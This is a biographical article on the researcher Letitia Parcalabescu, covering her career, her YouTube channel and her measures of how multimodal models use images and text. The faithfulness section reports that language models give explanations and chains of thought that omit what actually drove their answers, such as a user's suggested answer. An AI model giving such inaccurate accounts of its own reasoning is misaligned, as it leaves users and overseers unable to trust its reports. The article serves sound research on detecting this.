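# Letitia Parcalabescu: language-model researcher and host of AI Coffee Break

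## Education, doctorate and the AI Coffee Break channel

Letitia Parcalabescu (in Romanian, Letiția Pârcălăbescu) is an AI researcher at the German company Aleph Alpha. She earned her doctorate at Heidelberg University with a thesis on how AI models combine images and text. She also makes *AI Coffee Break with Letitia*, a YouTube channel that explains new AI research.

### From Brașov to Heidelberg

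Parcalabescu grew up in Romania and graduated in July 2013 from the Johannes Honterus school in Brașov, one of the German schools abroad. The German Academic Exchange Service (DAAD) gives graduates of such schools full scholarships to study a subject of their choice in Germany, and Parcalabescu held one from September 2013 to September 2016, according to her curriculum vitae. She chose Heidelberg because she was interested in astronomy and the faculty that housed the physics department had "astronomy" in its name, according to Mariani's profile of her for the Heidelberg Laureate Forum Foundation, *Keeping AI Honest*.

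She began studying physics in October 2013. She also tried some philosophy courses, which she found too speculative, and then came across computer science, which she liked because a program either runs or does not. By the end of her physics bachelor's in September 2016 she had, according to Mariani, collected about 300 credit points in computer science, when a degree required 180. She wrote one more thesis and earned a second bachelor's degree, in applied computer science, in September 2017.

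Both bachelor's theses were about cell tracking, in which software follows individual cells from one microscope image to the next. For the physics degree, she evaluated and improved an existing tracking pipeline. For the computer science degree, she applied active learning, in which the program selects the examples that would help it most if a human expert labeled them next. She completed her master's in physics in November 2018 with a thesis on drone images. It aimed to divide the images into meaningful regions before a program used them to reconstruct a three-dimensional scene, a technique known as structure from motion. By the time she left physics, she had been working on machine learning for images for about three years, and she told Mariani that she does not see herself very much as a physicist. She does think physics and machine learning are close, and says statistical physics and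 the theory of neural networks are similar enough that one can prove things about what a network is able to learn.

### The doctorate

In January 2019 Parcalabescu joined Heidelberg's Department of Computational Linguistics, where Anette Frank supervised her. Because she came from another discipline, she spent the first six months on qualifying studies and became a doctoral student in July 2019. Albert Gatt was her second supervisor. She submitted her thesis on May 15, 2024 and defended it on July 19, earning the highest grade, summa cum laude. Her university post ended that August.

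The thesis is about vision-and-language models. These are neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting a very large number of internal values) that take an image and a text together, such as a photograph of some cats and the question of how many there are. Researchers call each kind of input a modality, so these models have two. Software first cuts both inputs into tokens, which are pieces of words for the text and patches of the picture for the image. The "multimodal transformers" in the thesis title are networks of the now-standard design, in which the processing of one token can draw on information from other tokens, so a word can in principle use information from a patch of the image.

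Some of these models are encoders, which score or classify their input. Given the photograph and the caption "six cats on a sofa", an encoder can return a number for how well the two fit. Others are decoders, which generate text one token at a time, basing each token on the image, the question and the text so far. Chatbots that accept pictures are decoders, and a user can ask them for their reasons. A reason given after the answer is called a post-hoc explanation, and it comes too late to affect the answer. If the model writes out its reasoning first, that reasoning is called a chain of thought, and it becomes part of the text the model uses to produce its answer.

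Pârcălăbescu's main question in *Measuring the Contributions of Vision and Text Modalities in Multimodal Transformers* (2024) is whether such models "use and fuse vision and language information properly". She has two reasons for asking. First, a model that takes both images and text needs more computation and a more complicated design than a text model, which is only worthwhile if the model benefits from the images. Second, a model trained on text alone learns about the world only through what people have written, and people rarely write down what everybody can see, such as exactly how a cat's leg bends when it raises a paw. She grants that this second-hand knowledge is enough for a surprising range of tasks, such as answering bar exam questions, but considers it brittle.

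There is also reason to doubt that the models do what their designers want. Parcalabescu points out that text and images are very different material for a network to learn from. She estimates that ordinary language has perhaps fifty ways of describing something between a cat and a dog, while an image can pass from one to the other through changes in any of its millions of pixels. The patterns in text are therefore sparser and easier to exploit. Training data make this worse. Models often answer "two" to any question that begins "How many" because "two" was the most frequent answer in their training examples, a problem that other researchers had documented in 2017. A model can therefore score quite well without using the picture.

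Her answer to the question has three parts: VALSE, a set of test captions; MM-SHAP, a measure of how much image and text each contribute to a prediction; and CC-SHAP, a measure of how well a model's explanation matches its answer. Most of this work had already appeared as conference papers, and she counts twelve publications from her doctoral years.

She taught throughout this time and mostly ran the courses herself, from the lectures to the exam or final project. After a master's seminar on vision and language in the winter of 2019/20, she taught a master's course every summer on training models with data that nobody has labeled by hand. In the winters she taught bachelor's students how to design machine-learning experiments, and from 2023 she also taught deep learning to biologists at a Heidelberg graduate school. She and Frank co-supervised several theses, and two of the students, Julia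 Suter and Lillita Muradjan, became her co-authors.

### AI Coffee Break

Mariani traces the YouTube channel to classes Parcalabescu had to record during the Covid-19 pandemic because her internet connection was too slow to stream them to her students. On her university page, Parcalabescu dates "the birth of Ms. Coffee Bean", the channel's animated mascot, to May 31, 2020, during the term when she first taught the course on learning without annotated data.

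Parcalabescu was shy about being on camera, so at first she kept her face out of the videos and used the cartoon coffee bean instead. Once the videos found an audience, she decided to appear in person. Some strangers praised her haircut and others recommended long hair, and she concluded that people who want to say something bad will always find something. Friendly comments far outnumbered the rest. She kept the mascot after she began appearing. When the Munich Center for Machine Learning announced her as a guest on its *Digdeep Podcast* (2026), it still described a channel on which an animated coffee bean explains current research.

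Parcalabescu told Mariani, "I want to explain a paper that was published yesterday", and said she has no wish to make "the millionth video" on how a neural network works. She thinks authors often have trouble making their meaning clear and that it takes someone with expertise in the field to untangle it. This approach implies viewers who already know the basics, and Mariani describes the audience as fellow researchers and enthusiasts. Institutions that invite Parcalabescu, however, tend to present the channel as something for the general public.

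Parcalabescu says that she is not really a "science communicator", although her curriculum vitae lists the channel under science communication. She is probably objecting to the idea of a communicator as someone who repeats introductory material. The same heading includes Explanation Mark, a small partnership that she co-founded in August 2021 and that was still listed as active in 2024. Its legal name is Parcalabescu u. Trost; Nils Trost had been her co-author since a 2018 paper on software for biologists, and in 2021 the two of them wrote a paper with Frank on what "multimodality" should mean.

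Parcalabescu aims to cover what has just come out, but she also writes about older work on AI Coffee Break with Letitia, the blog she started alongside the channel on August 24, 2024. On September 14, 2024, she published a piece on how OpenAI had made its model o1 "think", two days after the company released the first version. o1 writes a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI had not disclosed in detail how it trained the model to do this, so she promised in the subtitle to cover both what "we think" and what "we already know". In December 2024 and January 2025, she wrote about two older methods for adapting language models, direct preference optimization, from 2023, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), from 2021.

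LoRA is an example of an older paper that is still worth studying. Adapting a large model to a new task used to mean adjusting all of its internal values. With LoRA, the programmer leaves each large table of values W unchanged and trains two narrow tables, B and A, whose product is a correction, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million values. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they hold 65,536, or about 0.4 percent as many. By 2025 the technique was in everyday use, including by many people who had never read the paper.

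A November 2025 video covered VaultGemma, a language model that Google had released that September and trained with differential privacy. Ordinary language models can memorize parts of their training text, including names, addresses and entire documents, and someone may later be able to extract them. Differential privacy counters this by adding random noise during training, according to The Decoder's *Google's VaultGemma shows the struggle to balance privacy and performance in AI*. To limit how much any single example can affect the model, the training program usually works out how each example would change it, trims any change that exceeds a fixed size, adds the changes together and mixes in the noise.

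"Not much" has an exact definition. Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ in one example, let M be the training procedure, noise included, and let S be any set of models that it might produce. The procedure is differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every such pair D and D′ and every S. The number ε, often called the privacy budget, limits how far one example can shift the odds, and δ is a small allowance for failure. For VaultGemma the company guarantees an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, as it states in Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma*. Since e² is about 7.4, no result of training can be more than about 7.4 times as likely with a given example as without it, if one ignores the tiny δ. Suppose that someone thinks there is an even chance that a certain passage was in the training data. However closely they study the finished model,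 they can never be justified in going above 88 percent.

This is a strong worst-case guarantee, though it is weaker than The Decoder's claim that tracing an output to a specific example becomes "statistically impossible". The guarantee also applies to one sequence, or stretch of training text, at a time. The model can still learn a fact that appears in many sequences, which is desirable for general knowledge but less reassuring for a secret copied into hundreds of documents.

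Larger batches of examples help reduce the effect of the noise, but they take more computation. A looser privacy budget also helps, but with diminishing returns unless the developer also uses more computation or data, according to Google Research's *VaultGemma*. With one billion parameters (the adjustable internal values), VaultGemma was the largest open model yet trained from scratch in this way, though it was still small for 2025. The subject suits her channel because the headline claim is easy to repeat but takes some mathematics to understand correctly.

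The channel has brought Parcalabescu other public work. In 2021 she co-hosted two episodes of the podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk*, and in 2022 she sat on a panel about popularizing machine-learning research at a Polish conference. In October 2023 she appeared on a podcast for the German business newspaper *Handelsblatt* and a program of the German public broadcaster ARD. She has also explained AI to three groups of children, the youngest aged five to seven, and called it the most exhausting hour and a half of her life.

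In 2022, Parcalabescu attended the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, a yearly meeting where young researchers spend time with winners of major prizes in mathematics and computer science. She went on an Abbe Grant, which the Carl Zeiss Foundation supports. There she met the computer scientist Lenore Blum, who knew the channel and had been looking for her. This seems to have been the encounter that meant most to her. The two have kept in touch, and Blum occasionally shares the videos. Parcalabescu says that because of the forum, she stopped feeling that she was disturbing people by talking to them. At big AI conferences, with some 20,000 participants, she had not bothered to think of a question for someone like the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, since a crowd of 200 would already be around him.

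### Two prizes in 2025

In the autumn of 2025 Parcalabescu won two awards within three weeks. On October 24 the Heidelberg University Foundation presented her with the Ruprecht Karls Prize for her thesis in computational linguistics. According to the announcement by IWR (2025), Heidelberg's center for scientific computing, the foundation has given the prize since 1990, generally to the year's five best doctoral theses, chosen from all subjects at the university.

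Parcalabescu received the KlarText Prize on November 13, as one of eight winners that year. The Klaus Tschira Foundation awards the €7,500 prize to young researchers who have written an outstanding thesis and can explain it to people outside the field. According to IWR (2025), her article "Two, three, or five cats?" explains how current AI models link images with text and why they often reach their limits.

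The cats come from the counting problem she had described in the thesis. She told Mariani that a question starting with "How many cats" already hints at the answer, since nobody would bother to ask if there were no cats or only one. Very large numbers are unlikely too: "Who the hell counts 277 cats?" A model can therefore answer "two" without using the picture and be right fairly often.

Heidelberg University's innovation office invited her to speak about the prize in February 2026 with Steffen Knoblauch, a geoinformatics researcher who had won it the same year she did. According to the university's summary of the discussion, *hei_INNOVATION Lunch & Learn* (2026), they encouraged younger colleagues to apply and said the writing is worth doing even for those who do not win, because explaining a thesis to a broad audience makes its author look at the findings afresh.

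## Measuring whether a model uses the image

Unimodal collapse occurs when a model takes two modalities as input but in effect relies on one. For example, it might answer "two" to any counting question, whatever the picture shows. Parcalabescu began by testing how well models count. To count cats properly, a model has to separate the individual animals in the picture, recognize them as cats and connect them to the word in the question.

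### The counting study

In *Seeing past words*, a paper for a 2021 workshop, Parcalabescu, Gatt and colleagues (2020) tested the encoder models LXMERT, ViLBERT and ViLBERT 12-in-1, a version of ViLBERT with further training on twelve tasks. All three had been trained to judge whether a caption fits an image, and ViLBERT could tell correct captions from randomly chosen ones about 97 percent of the time. The researchers then varied only the number in the caption, for example by stating that there were two, three, four or five magnets on a fridge. On this test, ViLBERT's accuracy was about 38 percent and LXMERT's was between 50 and 55 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. ViLBERT 12-in-1 reached 62 percent, but only when the researchers phrased the question and answer as a statement.

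They also blanked out the number and had LXMERT fill it in. For a picture of an octagon, it filled in "two" as the number of sides. On a test set with a more even spread of numbers, "two" made up 51 percent of its wrong answers.

In the most telling experiment, the researchers trained both versions of ViLBERT further, using only examples whose right answer was an even number. They then tested the models on odd numbers, which should be easy for a model that has learned to count. The models ranked the right number above a wrong one in only 11 to 18 percent of cases, far worse than guessing. Presumably they had learned that even numbers tend to be right.

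### VALSE

Parcalabescu, Cafagna and colleagues (2021) built *VALSE*, the benchmark promised in the counting paper to cover more of language, and presented it in 2022 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. VALSE has about 6,800 images, each with a correct caption and a foil, which is a caption made false by one small change. One caption reads "A cat plays with a pocket knife on a table", and in the foil the cat is underneath the table. Both captions mention the same objects, so a model can't choose between them just by recognizing a cat, a knife and a table.

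The foils cover six linguistic phenomena: existence (whether something is there), plurality, counting, spatial relations, actions, and coreference (what a pronoun refers to). For some of these, simple rules were enough to write the foils. For example, "There are no animals shown" becomes "There are animals shown", and four zebras become six. With prepositions and verbs, a rule can easily produce an odd sentence that a model could reject without the picture, so the researchers had language models suggest natural-sounding replacements. They also balanced the vocabulary so that a model couldn't identify foils by words that appear mainly in them.

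A foil also has to be false. A mother who scolds her son is also talking to him, so "A mother talks to her son" cannot be a foil for "A mother scolds her son". For plurality and spatial relations, the researchers ran a program that predicts whether one sentence follows from another, and kept only foils that it classed as contradicting the caption. They did not use it for actions because it would have thrown out too many good foils. Three people then looked at each image with both sentences, without knowing which was the foil. The researchers kept a pair if at least two of the three judged only the caption accurate. About 88 percent of the pairs passed.

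The two main ways to score a model on such pairs are pairwise accuracy and plain accuracy. Pairwise accuracy only requires the model to score the caption higher than the foil. Plain accuracy requires it to judge each sentence alone, accepting the caption and rejecting the foil. A model that gives the caption 0.9 and the foil 0.8 succeeds on pairwise accuracy, but under plain accuracy with a threshold of 0.5, it wrongly accepts the foil.

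The researchers tested five vision-and-language models without extra training. For comparison, they also tested two text-only language models, which pick the more probable sentence. The averages below include an older set of foils with swapped nouns. All figures are percentages, and guessing would give 50.

| Model | Pairwise, average | Plain, average | Pairwise, existence | Pairwise, spatial relations |
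|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLBERT 12-in-1 | 75.1 | 63.2 | 95.6 | 67.7 |
| CLIP | 64.0 | – | 66.9 | 64.3 |
| ViLBERT | 63.7 | 51.3 | 65.5 | 57.2 |
| LXMERT | 59.6 | 53.5 | 78.6 | 60.2 |
| VisualBERT | 46.4 | 48.8 | 39.7 | 39.7 |
| GPT-1 (text only) | 60.7 | – | 61.8 | 77.2 |
| GPT-2 (text only) | 60.1 | – | 58.0 | 75.0 |

The best model nearly solved the existence test, but on plain accuracy the other three models with a score were close to guessing. The text-only results show a weakness in the benchmark. On spatial relations, GPT-1, which saw only the text, beat all five models that were given the image, so many of those foils must still have sounded less plausible than the captions. The researchers reported this and treated the text-only scores as a baseline that models with images should beat.

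Decoder models later did much better. In *Evaluating Linguistic Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs in the Lens of Few-Shot Learning*, Dogan, Kesen and colleagues (2024) asked fourteen of them whether each sentence described its image and measured plain accuracy. Without worked examples in the prompt, the best model averaged 77.4 percent, but only 61.3 percent on spatial relations. With eight worked examples that included reasoning, another model reached 80.6 percent. All of these models are long out of date, and their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

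Even a high score would not show that a model uses the image, since a model can pick the right sentence for the wrong reason. In *From Vision to Language* (2026), Testa, Wong and colleagues, including Albert Gatt, gave two models Italian captions and foils about videos. On the order of events, one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL, chose correctly between options A and B 77 percent of the time. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities it assigned to the two full sentences, accuracy was 43 percent, below chance. They suspect that the wording of time expressions such as "before" explains part of the gap. To see where the video mattered, they blocked the flow of information from it to different parts of the prompt, and found that visual information entered mainly while the model was processing the two candidate sentences.

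Many ordinary benchmarks are even weaker evidence. In some evaluations, a model can answer as many as 70 percent of the questions without the image, according to DatologyAI's *DatBench* (2026).

### MM-SHAP

Measuring how far accuracy drops when the image is removed or replaced can understate how much a model uses it, as Parcalabescu and Frank (2022) explain in *MM-SHAP*, presented at ACL in 2023. If a model answers wrongly both with and without the image, accuracy doesn't drop, although the model may have used the image and misread it. Accuracy can also stay the same when the model is right. If the picture shows a dog and the caption describes a cat, a good model reports a mismatch, and it will still report one when the picture is removed.

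Parcalabescu and Frank therefore ignore whether the answer is correct and measure how much each token changes the model's output, for example the probability that a caption fits an image. They use the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and gives each player a fair share of what a team has won. Here the players are the tokens of the text and the image. Let N be the set of all n tokens, let S be a subset that stays visible while the rest are masked, and let val(S) be the model's output for that subset. The Shapley value of token j is

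φⱼ = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{j} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ val(S ∪ {j}) − val(S) ]

In other words, imagine starting with everything masked and revealing the tokens one by one in random order. The Shapley value is the average change in the output at the moment when token j appears. (The paper prints a version without the factor 1/n. This makes every value n times as large and has no effect on the final ratio.)

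To get from tokens to modalities, one adds up the absolute values for the text and for the image:

T-SHAP = Σ_text |φⱼ| / ( Σ_text |φⱼ| + Σ_image |φⱼ| )

V-SHAP is the rest, so the two always add up to 100 percent.

In the simplest case, the input is one text token and one image patch. Suppose the output is 0.1 with no input, 0.6 with only the text, 0.2 with only the image and 0.7 with both. Adding the text first raises the output from 0.1 to 0.6, and adding it second raises the output from 0.2 to 0.7. Both changes are 0.5, so the text's Shapley value is 0.5. The image adds 0.1 in either order, so its Shapley value is 0.1. The two values add up to the whole rise of 0.6, and T-SHAP, the text's share, is 0.5/0.6, or 83 percent.

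Real inputs have too many tokens for an exact calculation. An image with a typical caption comes to about 40 tokens, which gives more than a trillion possible subsets. For p tokens, the program draws 2p + 1 subsets at random, or 81 in this case. It masks a text token by replacing it with a placeholder and an image patch by turning it black. On the hardware of the time, one image and caption took 2 to 15 seconds, depending on the model. Parcalabescu and Frank accept that sampling makes the score for a single example approximate, but they argue that the errors average out over a whole dataset. Drawing more subsets gives a more exact score for a single example, and they did this for their own illustrations.

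### The dispute over which modality dominates

They applied the measure to CLIP, LXMERT and four variants of ALBEF, all encoders released between 2019 and 2021. On the VALSE captions, average T-SHAP was 50.7 percent for CLIP, 41.9 percent for LXMERT and between 56 and 62 percent for the ALBEF variants. CLIP's balance is expected, because it processes image and text separately and compares them only at the end. None of these averages is close to 0 or 100, so the models used both modalities even where they leaned toward one. Further training could shift the balance. Among the ALBEF variants, the one for answering questions depended most on text and the one for locating objects depended least.

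These numbers bear on a disagreement between two papers from 2021. As Parcalabescu and Frank describe it, Gat, Schwartz and Schwing swapped images and captions for unrelated ones and concluded that text consistently matters more. Stella Frank (not Anette Frank, the co-author of MM-SHAP), Bugliarello and Elliott removed parts of the input and had the models predict what was missing. The models needed the image to predict words but could predict missing parts of the image without the text, so they concluded that vision matters more. LXMERT was the only model that appeared in both papers.

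MM-SHAP suggests that there is no general answer, since ALBEF relied more on text and LXMERT more on the image. Parcalabescu and Anette Frank sided with Stella Frank's group on LXMERT because its T-SHAP was 41.9 percent. But that conclusion depends on the task. When LXMERT answered questions about images, its T-SHAP was 51.5 percent on one dataset and 57.8 percent on another, closer to what Gat's group had found. Some of the dispute probably came from testing the same model on different tasks.

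VALSE includes an adversarial counting test in which every correct number is at least four and every foil uses a number from zero to three, so a model that favors small numbers will choose the foil. LXMERT's pairwise accuracy was 69.2 percent when all the numbers were small and 42.6 percent on the adversarial test, yet its T-SHAP fell only from 47.3 to 46.4 percent. Parcalabescu and Frank take this as a sign that MM-SHAP measures how much a model uses each modality, whether or not the model succeeds. This is reasonable, but it means that a model can draw on the image for about half of its output and still fail to count the objects in it. The score therefore did not detect the bias that had prompted the research.

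### Objections and later work

The first problem is that a photograph masked with black squares is unlike anything in normal training data, so the model's output may reflect the damage as well as the missing information. Amit, Kashyap and colleagues (2025) raise this criticism, among others, in *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations*. Parcalabescu and Frank defend their procedure on other grounds. They black out the pixels before the model processes the image, so information about a hidden patch can't leak in through its neighbors, and the same method works for models with very different designs. This makes comparisons between models fairer.

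Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, replace the masks with realistic alternatives. Their program edits the image and the text until the model's prediction changes, then restores one modality at a time. They tried it on models they had trained to depend on only the image or only the text, and it identified the right modality for every input. But the method requires training generators for both kinds of input, and the result depends on which alternatives the search finds.

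Patch size also matters, because many tiny contributions can add up to a large total. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore try to keep the number of image and text tokens similar. They use more and smaller patches when the text is longer, and usually end up with 16. Pollard and Wray (2025) encountered the same problem with video in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*. When they summed the contributions, video contributed less than its share in five of the six models they tested. The exception, VideoLLaMA3, took up to 180 frames per video. They therefore also calculated the average contribution per frame or word, and by that measure video contributed less than text in VideoLLaMA3 too.

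The absolute values make the score more sensitive to such choices. Suppose someone cuts the image in the worked example into two patches worth +0.3 and −0.2. They still add up to 0.1, but their absolute values add up to 0.5, so T-SHAP falls from 83 to 50 percent although the model is the same. Parcalabescu and Frank chose absolute values because they wanted to know whether a token is active at all, whichever way it pushes the output. The choice makes sense for that purpose, but a high V-SHAP can come from patches that largely cancel each other out.

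The score also cannot show whether a model combines the two modalities. For example, one model's output might be 0.1 with no input or with either input alone, and 0.7 with both. A second model's output might also be 0.1 with no input, but 0.4 with either input alone and 0.7 with both. T-SHAP is 50 percent for both models, although only the first needs the combination. Hasić and colleagues calculate the interaction separately, and their formula gives 0.6 for the first model and zero for the second. *MultiSHAP* (2025) does something similar for individual pairs of patches and words. Amit and colleagues divide the information into what each modality provides alone, what both provide, and what only their combination provides. But their final percentages use only the first part, so they also leave out the combination.

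In *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music*, Morais and Fuentes (2025) extended MM-SHAP from images to audio, applying it to two models that answer multiple-choice questions about music. The more accurate model, Qwen-Audio, answered 47 percent of the questions correctly with an audio share of 21 percent, while the other answered 32 percent correctly with an audio share of 47 percent. A small share does not mean that a model ignores the sound. When Qwen-Audio correctly named a bell, the parts of the recording that contributed most to the word "bell" included the moment when it rang. Morais and Fuentes also found that tying the number of audio segments to the length of the text can make the segments too short to be meaningful. With 100 text tokens and a ten-second clip, each segment lasts a tenth of a second.

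*Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026) applies the approach to speech recognition from sound and lip movements, building on Parcalabescu and Frank's later version for decoder models. *Multi-modal Data Spectrum* (2025) describes MM-SHAP as one of the more sophisticated methods but uses the older measure by Gat's group for its simplicity.

*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) still uses Shapley values, but it returns to dividing up accuracy and keeps the values' signs. Text had the largest value in nine models, including Gemini 2.5. In six of them, audio had a negative value, meaning that clean sound made the answers worse on average. Taking absolute values would have counted this harm as use of the audio.

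## Measuring whether an explanation matches the answer

MM-SHAP requires many runs of a model and access to its output probabilities. Most people who want to know why a chatbot gave an answer just ask it. The reply can sound sensible and still have little to do with how the model arrived at the answer. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the answer, and by 2023 several research groups had published tests for faithfulness. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Parcalabescu and Frank argue that these tests measure something other than faithfulness. They presented the paper at ACL in 2024.

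### What the tests compare

In the counterfactual edits test, which Pepa Atanasova and colleagues published in 2023, a program inserts words into a question. If the answer changes and the explanation doesn't mention the inserted words, the explanation counts as unfaithful. Parcalabescu and Frank asked models which statement goes against common sense, that lobsters live in the ocean or that they live in the mountains. LLaMA 2-13b wrongly picked the ocean. When the program changed the wording to "Lobsters in the least live in the ocean", the model switched to the mountains and explained that it was absurd to think lobsters live there. The explanation was true, but it failed the test because it didn't mention "in the least", the phrase that had changed the answer.

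Even this simple rule is hard to apply. In one example, adding the word "offensively" changed Mistral-7b-chat's answer from right to wrong. Parcalabescu and Frank list the model's explanation as faithful, saying it mentions the edit, but the explanation they print does not contain the word.

Miles Turpin and colleagues designed the biasing features test, also from 2023, for chains of thought. Suppose a user asks whether 3! (3 × 2 × 1) equals 3 or 6 and adds that the suggested answer is 3. If the model now writes "3! = 3" and chooses 3 without mentioning the suggestion, its chain of thought is unfaithful. Parcalabescu and Frank object that nobody should expect a model to report an influence it does not recognize. They may be right, but an explanation that omits the influence is still inaccurate.

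Parcalabescu and Frank's main objection to both tests is that they change the input and compare the outputs without examining how the model produced them. The tests therefore measure self-consistency, or agreement between the answer and the explanation, which Parcalabescu and Frank call necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model could use different parameters for answers and explanations and still produce texts that match. A pass is also provisional, because the next edit might expose a contradiction. They compare the tests to a police officer who questions a suspect for hours, and would prefer something like a lie detector, which picks up signs that the suspect cannot easily suppress. Human judges can't determine whether an explanation is faithful either, since people who could tell would not need the explanation.

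The "not sufficient" half of the claim is convincing, but the "necessary" half is less so, because Parcalabescu and Frank also acknowledge that a model could use the same parameters to produce two contradictory outputs. Whether such a model is unfaithful depends on what counts as the process behind an answer, which the usual definition doesn't specify.

### How CC-SHAP works

Their own measure, CC-SHAP, compares the input tokens behind the answer with the input tokens behind the explanation. It starts from Shapley values, as MM-SHAP does. An explanation has many tokens, however, and each input token has a separate Shapley value for every one of them. Let φⱼᵗ be the value of input token j for output token t. The program first divides by the total size of all the values for that output token:

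rⱼᵗ = φⱼᵗ / Σᵢ |φᵢᵗ|

This puts all output tokens on the same scale. The program then averages over the T tokens of the output:

cⱼ = (1/T) · Σₜ rⱼᵗ

It does this once for the answer, which gives a list of contributions A, and once for the explanation, which gives a list E. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

CC-SHAP = Σⱼ AⱼEⱼ / ( √(Σⱼ Aⱼ²) · √(Σⱼ Eⱼ²) )

Suppose the question has three tokens, which contribute 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to the answer, and the explanation has two tokens. The Shapley values for the first explanation token are 0, 0.02 and 0.08. Dividing them by their total of 0.1 gives 0, 0.2 and 0.8. The values for the second are 0.12, 0.12 and 0.36, which become 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Without this division, the second explanation token would count six times as much as the first. Averaging the two lists gives 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, so the explanation depends mostly on the question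 token that contributed least to the answer. The top of the formula is 0.07 + 0.04 + 0.07 = 0.18 and the bottom is 0.54, which gives a score of 0.33. Identical lists score 1, unrelated ones 0 and exactly opposite ones −1. Unlike T-SHAP, CC-SHAP keeps the signs, so a token that pushes toward the answer but away from the explanation lowers the score.

The measure works for post-hoc explanations and chains of thought, and doesn't require anyone to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. It also shows which tokens cause a low score. It took about four minutes per example, while the biasing features test needs only two runs of the model.

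Parcalabescu and Frank say that CC-SHAP, too, measures self-consistency. They also describe it as a step closer to the model's inner workings, but that is generous, because the Shapley values come entirely from the model's output probabilities. CC-SHAP gives a more detailed picture of the model's behavior without looking inside it.

### Eleven models, five tasks

Earlier researchers had tried their tests on different models and different data, so nobody could compare the results. Parcalabescu and Frank ran the tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task, and called the collection the Comparative Consistency Bank. They say they ran eight existing tests but name only seven. The models were base and chat versions of LLaMA 2, Mistral and Falcon, plus the older GPT-2.

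Four of the seven tests come from Tamera Lanham and colleagues and alter the chain of thought. Early answering cuts it short, the filler tokens test replaces it with dots, and adding mistakes puts an error into it. If the model uses the chain, its answer should change in these three tests. Paraphrasing rewords the chain, and the answer should stay the same. The table gives results for e-SNLI, a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The figures for the existing tests are the percentage of examples that passed.

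| Test | LLaMA 2-7b | LLaMA 2-7b-chat | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual edits | 65 | 52 | 58 |
| Biasing features | 1 | 38 | 100 |
| Early answering | 53 | 27 | 0 |
| Filler tokens | 57 | 27 | 0 |
| Adding mistakes | 58 | 18 | 0 |
| Paraphrasing | 47 | 71 | 100 |
| CC-SHAP, post-hoc | −0.11 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | −0.02 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

For LLaMA 2-7b, the share of explanations counted as faithful ranges from 1 to 65 percent depending on the test. GPT-2 shows how tests can disagree. Its answers barely change whatever the researchers insert or remove, so it passes tests where the answer should stay the same, even though its accuracy on the task is close to guessing, and fails tests where the answer should change.

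Because the tests disagree, they can't all be measuring the same thing. One of them could still measure faithfulness, so Parcalabescu and Frank rely on their argument about inner workings to conclude that none does.

Parcalabescu and Frank found that chat versions were generally more self-consistent than base versions. On CC-SHAP, the chat version scored higher in 22 of 25 comparisons for post-hoc explanations and in 17 of 25 for chains of thought. The pattern is much less regular on the existing tests, as the LLaMA columns show. They saw no effect of model size between 7 and 40 billion parameters, but they do not rule one out.

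CC-SHAP agreed most often with counterfactual edits, but the agreement was weak. Only one of the 55 correlations between the two, one for each combination of model and task, exceeded 0.3. When Parcalabescu and Frank repeated the tests three times on one task with seven models, CC-SHAP's results barely changed, while those of the existing tests varied considerably because the models wrote different explanations each time.

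### Decoders that explain pictures

In *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (2024), Parcalabescu and Frank extended both of their measures to models that answer questions about images and explain their answers. They tested four decoders with 7 billion parameters each, released between October 2023 and August 2024. They published the study in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

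To calculate T-SHAP for a longer output, they first scale and average the Shapley values as in CC-SHAP. The first four columns of figures below come from 100 examples per dataset, and the accuracies come from all of VALSE. "Photo questions" are open questions from VQA, a standard dataset, and the explanations are post-hoc. T-SHAP and accuracy are percentages.

| Model | T-SHAP, answer (photo questions) | T-SHAP, explanation (photo questions) | CC-SHAP (photo questions) | CC-SHAP (VALSE) | Pairwise accuracy (VALSE) | Plain accuracy (VALSE) |
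|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 87 | 63 | 0.22 | −0.04 | 83 | 50 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 97 | 69 | −0.07 | −0.06 | 85 | 56 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 89 | 84 | 0.12 | −0.05 | 79 | 59 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 85 | 83 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 88 | 76 |

The gap between the two accuracies is large. In the pairwise setting, a decoder sees the caption and the foil together and can pick the one that sounds more plausible. When judging one sentence at a time, BakLLaVA rejected every caption and every foil, so its accuracy was exactly 50 percent. Only mPLUG-Owl3 beat the 63.2 percent that the encoder ViLBERT 12-in-1 reached years earlier. On the counting test that penalizes a preference for small numbers, pairwise accuracy was 89 percent for mPLUG-Owl3 and between 59 and 73 percent for the others.

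All four models relied mainly on text for their answers, far more than the encoders had. Some of this is unavoidable because the text includes the question and the instructions, which a model needs in order to answer. A model can also have a high text share and still use the picture well. For example, mPLUG-Owl3 had a T-SHAP of 85 percent and answered 86 percent of the photo questions correctly.

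The text share fell by 1 to 30 percentage points when the models explained their answers. Parcalabescu and Frank report that on VALSE the fall was larger for chains of thought than for post-hoc explanations in all four models. On the open questions, however, LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral showed a slightly larger fall for post-hoc explanations. The two researchers find the shift suspicious and question why a model would need the image to explain a decision it had made mostly without it.

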